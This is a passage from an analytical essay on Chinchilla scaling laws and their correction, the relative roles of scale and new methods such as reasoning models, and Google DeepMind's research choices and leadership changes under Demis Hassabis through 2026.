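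The team tested the idea by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10²³ for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so their compute budgets were similar. The table shows what the formula predicts for each model, first with the published constants and then with a later correction. The entries are rounded, so some columns are off by 0.001.

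| Part of the loss | Gopher, published | Chinchilla, published | Gopher, corrected | Chinchilla, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Limited training (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.993 | 1.937 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. With the published constants, making the model four times smaller raises the loss by 0.03, but training it on almost five times as much text lowers the loss by 0.09. Together, these changes slightly raise the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, from 13.6% to 14.4%.

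The improvement on tests was larger. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of 62 tasks, it also did worse on only four, including one on mathematical induction and one on logical arguments. These few results could be due to chance, but they are weak evidence that better prediction did not reliably improve reasoning.

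The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants even less accurate. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which roughly halve Chinchilla's predicted advantage.

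But the correction strengthened the study's practical advice. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one gives about 20, which matches the study's two other methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) resolved a separate doubt about how the team had counted parameters, and got the same ratio under three different counts. The ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model with much more training, because smaller models cost less to run.

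The formula also shows why returns diminish. With the corrected constants, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text would need 100 times the computing power but would lower the loss only from 1.974 to 1.886. The constants describe one way of building and training models. A better architecture or cleaner text would change them by an amount the formula cannot predict.

Hassabis had similar reservations. He told Patel that scaling laws don't "work by magic", because engineers have to adjust the training recipe at each new size, and that predictions several orders of magnitude ahead sometimes fail. *Skaling* (2026) supports him on long-range prediction. In its tests, the Chinchilla formula's errors were at least three times as large far beyond the range of the fitted models as within it. Hassabis also warned that a lower loss doesn't always bring the abilities that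 developers want.

### What became of the other gaps

**Learning from few examples.** On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Chinchilla answered 16.6% of the questions correctly with no worked examples in its prompt, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64. Its weights did not change, and nobody had designed any part of the network for learning from examples. The ability came with large-scale training on text. Some of the gain probably came from learning what form the answers should take, since five examples helped almost as much as 64.

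However, the model first needed 1.4 trillion tokens of training. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million words, thousands of times fewer. Scaling has produced models that learn a task quickly, but only after far more training than a person gets.

**Transfer.** DQN learned each Atari game separately, while a single language model can answer questions in dozens of subjects. Hassabis told Patel that when large models get better at coding, their general reasoning can improve too, though he wanted much more evidence of this. Scaling has improved transfer, but it is hard to say by how much, because a model that has read about almost every subject may be recalling what it knows about each one rather than carrying a skill from one to another. Hassabis still complained about models' uneven performance in 2026, which suggests that transfer is incomplete.

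The gap in continual learning has changed least. In 2024 Hassabis wanted an assistant that could remember a conversation from 100 conversations ago, and he said a longer context window would not be enough. In January 2026 he still considered the problem unsolved. Elastic weight consolidation has not closed the gap, and larger context windows have only made it less of a problem in practice.

Planning improved more from a change of method than from an increase in size. Hassabis told Patel in February 2024 that large models lacked a planning system like AlphaZero's, which could link lines of reasoning and search among them. He argued that a system with a better model of the world needs less search. A traditional chess program examines millions of positions before each move, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a grandmaster perhaps a few hundred.

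Reasoning models became common over the following year. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, rewarding it for answers that a computer can confirm are right. This differs from AlphaZero, which searched a branching tree of moves, but it is close to what Hassabis had asked for.

### Scale or new ideas?

OpenAI's models allow a fairly clean comparison of scale with new methods. A model learns to predict text during pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterward. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss therefore does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but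 capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Broader trends in AI progress fit this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each laboratory sped up when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, that training is a likely cause. But the dates are approximate, and he raises this as a question.

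In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He compared downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones were still better. They improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading private models.

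In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that pretraining is important. He wrote that most other techniques are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is consistent with this, because it shows that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a strong base model but doesn't test whether it could do so without one.

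Pachocki also published OpenAI's pretraining losses. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for some later models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. It concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training done after pretraining.

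Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

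The Chinchilla formula would not predict this acceleration from steady growth in computing power. OpenAI either suddenly used much more computing power, found better methods, or did both. The LessWrong user gw argues for both in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem it applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. This is plausible, but the public figures don't show how much each contributed. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. Broader capability scores show no matching acceleration. METR has since suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

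It may not be possible to divide the credit between scale and ideas. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the computing power four times as efficient. Hassabis told Patel much the same, and said that ideas that work only at a large scale are more valuable. A laboratory would need both the idea and the computing power to benefit.

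These gains have added up quickly in mathematics. In July 2025 Hassabis told Fridman that AI might "eventually" solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. gw infers that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a pretraining loss of about 0.76. Better pretraining therefore probably helped, in addition to reasoning.

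This weakens the case that long chains of reasoning still need a breakthrough, at least in mathematics, where a system can check its steps. It is less informative about planning a career or running a company, where mistakes may not show for years. It also doesn't settle Hassabis's doubts about creativity. He told Fridman that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than proving it, and people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before AI solved it.

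### Does the brain deserve some of the credit?

Hassabis could reply that these successes rest on ideas from brain science. When Patel asked him about neuroscience, Hassabis said it had inspired reinforcement learning and "even the notion of attention", among other things. He said DeepMind had explored attention before the transformer, in less elegant and less general designs.

His case is stronger for reinforcement learning, since the inventors of temporal-difference learning drew on experiments with animals. The link between attention in transformers and attention in people is looser. A transformer weights each word available to it by relevance to the current word, then combines information from all of them in those proportions. People attend to some things because they can't process everything, whereas a transformer processes every available word before weighting it. In Marr's terms, the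 goal is similar but the procedure is different. The Google researchers who designed the transformer wanted a network that computers could train quickly by processing many words in parallel.

Even if Hassabis is right about both, the 2017 paper made a stronger claim, that neuroscience would become *increasingly* indispensable. Past influence isn't enough to support that. If the claim were right, progress since 2017 should have depended more and more on new findings about the brain, but the Chinchilla team improved language models by fitting curves to training runs, and reasoning models improved when developers rewarded answers that a computer could check. The prediction is most likely to prove right in continual learning, which scaling has not solved and which the brain manages at least partly through replay.

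## What Google DeepMind did

In 2017 DeepMind's research matched what Hassabis, then its chief executive, was writing about the brain. Google DeepMind says that when it started in 2010 it brought together fields including neuroscience, machine learning, engineering and mathematics. The founders doubted that language could lead to AGI. According to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography for which Mallaby met Hassabis regularly for almost three years, their business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" mistaken. DeepMind's best-known programs instead learned by playing games, first Atari, then Go, then StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map and must carry out a long-term plan while responding to attacks.

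### Gaia and the neuroscience team

Around 2017 DeepMind built a simulated natural landscape called Gaia, which Mallaby describes in UX Magazine's *Inside the Infinity Machine*. The researchers had found their earlier simulations too regular, like rooms full of right angles and identical chairs. They thought human intelligence had developed through contact with nature, where every leaf and bush is slightly different, and that artificial intelligence might need something similar. In Gaia, they gave agents tasks such as picking apples.

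Gaia failed, and Mallaby blames a lack of computing power. An agent that never picks an apple never gets a reward to learn from. If picking one takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 10 million attempts is about 1 in 110,000, and a thousand times more attempts would raise that only to about 1%. If Gaia's real odds were similar, it needed a better way to explore as well as more computing power.

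DeepMind also had its own neuroscience team. Matthew Botvinick came on sabbatical from Princeton in 2015, stayed, and was leading the team by 2019, according to a Carnegie Mellon University profile. DeepMind still had a neuroscience group after it merged with Google Brain. In an undated blog post, Balcombe describes a Neuroscience Lab at Google DeepMind under Kevin Miller and Zeb Kurth-Nelson. She calls Geoffrey Hinton a Nobel laureate, so she must have written it after October 2024.

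The lab's purpose appears to be using AI to help neuroscience. Hassabis's 2017 paper welcomed this, but mainly argued that neuroscience could help AI. To explain how people and animals make decisions, the lab's researchers start with a simple model that a person can understand and use small neural networks to fill the gaps in the theory. They tested this on data from more than 800 people who played a reward-learning game. Another Google DeepMind scientist, Kim Stachenfeld, works on AI-inspired models of the brain and uses AI to analyse brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*.

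Balcombe still considers neuroscience the most valuable source of clues for AI, but her most recent example of a working AI system using an idea from the brain is replay in DQN, which she dates to 2015. There is no sign that Google closed the group or changed its direction on a particular date. The group seems to have continued while the company's main project developed elsewhere.

### The merger with Google Brain

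In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described this as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that the laboratory needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution". He said the merger would combine its researchers with the computing power needed for new breakthroughs and products. He named deep reinforcement learning and transformers among the two groups' achievements and did not mention the brain, although a staff announcement would be unlikely to discuss theories of intelligence.

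He gave a more specific reason in February 2026, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. Even Google, he said, "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects". Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a laboratory with half the computing power, used as efficiently as possible, would have roughly 13% more of the loss that better training can remove. If Hassabis had thought that size mattered little, two smaller projects with different ideas might have been the better choice.

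The combined laboratory built Gemini and moved closer to Google's products. Hassabis told Bloomberg the following year that he was still learning how to launch products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. He told Fortune that it took 12 to 18 months to rebuild Google's internal systems to get new models into products such as Search quickly. By the end of 2025, pressure from Gemini had led OpenAI to declare a "code red". Mallaby said in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that the big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis had "counterpunched".

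### Competition or evidence?

Competition could explain all of this even if Hassabis's beliefs about intelligence did not change. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography, says that after ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model. Five months after ChatGPT's release, around the time of the merger, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," as quoted in the LessWrong article *Book review*.

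But Mallaby dates the change of mind to 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. He told UX Magazine that Hassabis had considered OpenAI's first two GPT models, from 2018 and 2019, a dead end because he thought a system that learned only from words would lack grounding. Mallaby said GPT-3 changed his mind because its answers looked too intelligent to be mere repetition. Mallaby's interviews took place after ChatGPT came out, when Hassabis had reason to remember changing his mind early. Still, DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla before ChatGPT's release, which supports Mallaby's date.

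Hassabis also gave Mallaby two reasons that concern intelligence rather than business. They were grounding, which he also discussed with Patel, and the variety of human behaviour. In *The Infinity Machine* he says he would once have guessed that describing everything people might do would take something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10¹³, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of them.

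Here he confuses the size of a sample with the size of what it came from. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, there would be about 10²³, ten billion times his estimate for all human experience. The success of language models shows that a network can learn general patterns from a comparatively tiny sample of what people could say. That is a good reason to take language models more seriously, but not to think human life has so little variety.

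GPT-3 contradicted Hassabis's view of language, and it also came from a rival, OpenAI. According to a passage from the biography in *Book review*, he and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". He could have learned from GPT-3 both that this was wrong and that his company was falling behind. Most plausibly, GPT-3 convinced him that language models could understand much more than he had expected, and ChatGPT then forced Google to make them its main project.

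A lab's work is good evidence of its leader's beliefs only if he was free to choose it and his beliefs and his employer's interests favored different choices. Gemini therefore shows little about what Hassabis thought, because after ChatGPT almost anyone running Google's AI research would have built it, even someone who expected language models to stall well short of AGI. DeepMind's language research before ChatGPT is better evidence, because the lab was under less pressure to do it.

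Google DeepMind also kept up a variety of research afterwards, when it could have put everything into Gemini. Hassabis backed so many different projects that the laboratory missed both ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the episode summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. The blogger millicosm, in *Book Review*, lists weather prediction, automated theorem proving, video, and text diffusion, which generates a whole passage at once and refines it instead of writing word by word. If Hassabis had been sure that scaling language models would be enough, he would probably have funded less of this. But millicosm also suspects that he found this work more interesting than making language models bigger, in which case it reflects his tastes as much as his view of whether scaling would be enough.

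### Can anyone check the even split?

Hassabis says half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, but this is hard to check from outside, partly because he has not said how he measures effort. If 500 researchers built the next Gemini with 90% of the chips while another 500 explored new ideas with the rest, the split would be even by headcount but nine to one by computing power. If Google could not support two frontier projects in 2023, the innovation work probably used much less than half the chips.

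Google DeepMind's publications are a poor guide to how it divides its spending between scaling and new methods. A very large training run may lead to a single technical report, while a small team with little computing power can publish several papers, and a company has good reason to keep its most valuable methods secret. Gemini releases don't show the split either, because each version combines greater scale with new methods.

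In 2026 Google DeepMind moved some staff towards Gemini. It broke up the team behind AlphaFold, the protein structure prediction program for which Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of a Nobel Prize. For nine years its science division had organised projects around concrete "grand challenges" of this kind. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the division's head, Pushmeet Kohli, told the Financial Times that "the strategy has evolved". The division now also builds Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

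Breaking up the team does not show that Google had lost interest in new ideas. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, asked in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026), "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Where some of the researchers went is more telling. Earlier in the year, Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler had joined Code Strike, an internal group trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding.

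### The innovation half

Several lines of research fit what Hassabis calls innovation, including world models such as Genie and work that adds the methods of AlphaGo and AlphaZero to language models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a version of Gemini to translate mathematical problems into a formal language, then searched for proofs that a computer could check. It learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. A year later the method had moved from a separate system into the main model, and an advanced version of Gemini explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

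Some of Google's published work on memory and continual learning came from Google Research, a separate division, so it may not belong in Hassabis's half. Google Research's Titans design, from the end of 2024, has a memory module whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. The weights change more when the input is unexpected. The designers connected this to human memory, since people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. Of the work described here, Titans is the closest to what Hassabis wanted from neuroscience.

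AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how hard it is to separate the two halves. It uses Gemini to improve computer programs by a process similar to natural selection:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database and gives it to Gemini, together with other earlier attempts and their scores.
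3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it automatically.
5. It adds good results to the database, keeping a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't get stuck on one, and returns to the second step.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers that needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice solves the four-by-four case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by about 1%.

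Gemini's weights do not change during this process, and what AlphaEvolve discovers stays in the database, so it doesn't solve continual learning. It also needs a task that a computer can score, which rules out many of the problems Hassabis cares about. The project could reasonably count as either innovation or scaling, because its search procedure is new, but its suggestions improve when Gemini improves, and its discoveries make Gemini cheaper to train.

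Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study behaviour, so AI again helped the study of minds, as it did in the Neuroscience Lab. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), AlphaEvolve wrote programs that predict how people and language models choose in strategic situations. On data not used to develop them, the programs clearly beat an established model designed for human behaviour. They did about as well as a neural network at predicting people, and better at predicting Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1. The comparison used the best of three attempts by each method.

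### August 2026 and after

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer and one of the creators of DQN, took over its research and Gemini as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

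His explanation fits the forecasts he had been making all year, but the laboratory was also in trouble. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some company sources blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), which also reported widespread pushback from employees. The departures reached both sides of the research portfolio:

| Researcher | Known for | Left in 2026 for |
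|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo | – |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-leading Gemini | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| Oriol Vinyals | AlphaStar (StarCraft II), co-leading Gemini | Discovery Loop |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist | Discovery Loop |

Silver had left in February and Shazeer in June, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Dean founded Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two other Google veterans to automate scientific research, with Alphabet as an investor. Google also moved some DeepMind teams back into the parent company, and three weeks later Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president, agreed to return as vice president of research, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. From August, the laboratory's choices are better evidence of Kavukcuoglu's and Pichai's views than of Hassabis's.

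That month millicosm predicted a "slow slide into irrelevance" for Google DeepMind. By October Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend on the laboratory's internal measure of capability. Google credited more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Adding computing power is clearly scaling. "Organisational investment" is vaguer and could include research on new methods, but Google did not attribute the gain to a breakthrough. It also reported that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

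Kavukcuoglu sounded more confident in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI had begun to help much more during the autumn, or if it was contributing a great deal without raising the overall rate of progress. If AI systems take over more of the research, they might find the missing ideas themselves, and a laboratory could then reach a breakthrough partly by scaling. A November essay from the DeepMind Institute lists scaling and paradigm shifts as two of four separate routes beyond AGI.
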